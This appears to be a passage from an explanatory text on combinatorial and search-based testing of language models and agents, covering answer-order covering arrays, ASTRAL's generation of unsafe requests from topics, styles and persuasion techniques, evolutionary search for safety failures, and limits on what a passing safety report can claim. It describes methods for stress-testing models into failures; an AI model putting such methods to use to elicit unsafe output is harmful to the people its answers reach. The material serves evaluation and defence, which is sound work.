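Some of the earliest tests avoided the problem by choosing a factor with a complete list of values. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, a workshop paper at the software testing conference ICST, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) changed the order of the answers in multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders. The team used six, the fewest that together put any three answers in every possible relative order.

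GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer in at least one of the six orders on 46% of the 1,465 questions. The rate ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra, where the model got only 21% of the original questions right. In four subjects, the team also tried all the other orders. Of the questions on which the model changed its answer in any order, 78%, 88%, 90% and 100% had shown a change in the six orders alone.

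However, the model sometimes gave different answers even when the question and order were the same, so some of these changes may have been random. The researchers suggest that a covering array for language models may need to include each combination more than once. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old.

Other researchers have chosen factors for open-ended text. *ASTRAL* (2025) generates unsafe requests that combine a topic, a writing style and a persuasion technique, and its developers suggest adding the language of the request as a factor. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes how ASTRAL was used to test that model before release.

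*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing such combinations. It tested six models on unsafe requests and several versions of an in-car assistant on searches for places such as restaurants. Tests based on four-way combinations found about as many failures on unsafe requests as random tests. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered the tests that came closest to causing a failure, found an average of 2.5 times as many failures as the existing methods.

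The random tests may have done so well because each run included about a thousand of them. For the office agent, that many random tests would cover almost every four-way combination.

A method that finds more failures doesn't always find more kinds of failure. When the researchers grouped similar failures, the four-way and random tests reached more of the groups than the search did on four of the six models given unsafe requests. On GPT-5-chat, one of the harder models to break, the search reached 98% of the groups and the other two methods reached 96%. A team could therefore start with a covering array to try every small combination, then search around the failures it finds.

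In a larger follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), the same researchers ran over a million tests on five systems, including a BMW prototype that controls car functions such as windows and lights. Guided search again found substantially more failures than random or four-way testing in nearly all setups. When the researchers rewarded the search for varying its tests, it found fewer failures but more kinds of them.

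In these studies, a language model turned each combination into a request. Experts checked 50 of the navigation requests and judged 93.5% valid on average. A few tests may therefore not contain the combination they were meant to, and a covering array that includes a combination only once could leave it untested.

### What a passing report can claim

Testers can't check every safety claim by prompting the model. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) examined 56 safety claims in two system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Testers could check 29 of them this way. Most of the other 27 concerned either behaviour that a user can't observe or the developer's own evaluation process.

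A report also has to identify the whole agent. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that tests of a model can't establish how every agent built on it will behave, because each agent's instructions, memory and tools also affect what it does. The old report no longer describes the office agent once that agent gets a new tool.

The number of runs also limits what the team can claim. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation in an agent's behaviour from uncertainty in the measured result. If the team runs 120 tests five times each and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the average failure rate over those tests is below 0.5%. But if a combination appears in only one test, its five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% at the same confidence level.

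A report on the office agent could say:

> The team tested version 3.1 of the office agent, with the tools and instructions in Annex A, from 1 to 4 December 2026. The 120 tests include every combination of three levels of the factors in Annex B, and 78% of the combinations of four. The team ran each test five times after the repair described in Annex C and saw no unauthorised disclosure. A combination that appears in only one test could still fail in up to 45% of runs (95% confidence). The tests give no assurance about other factors, other versions of the agent or untested combinations.
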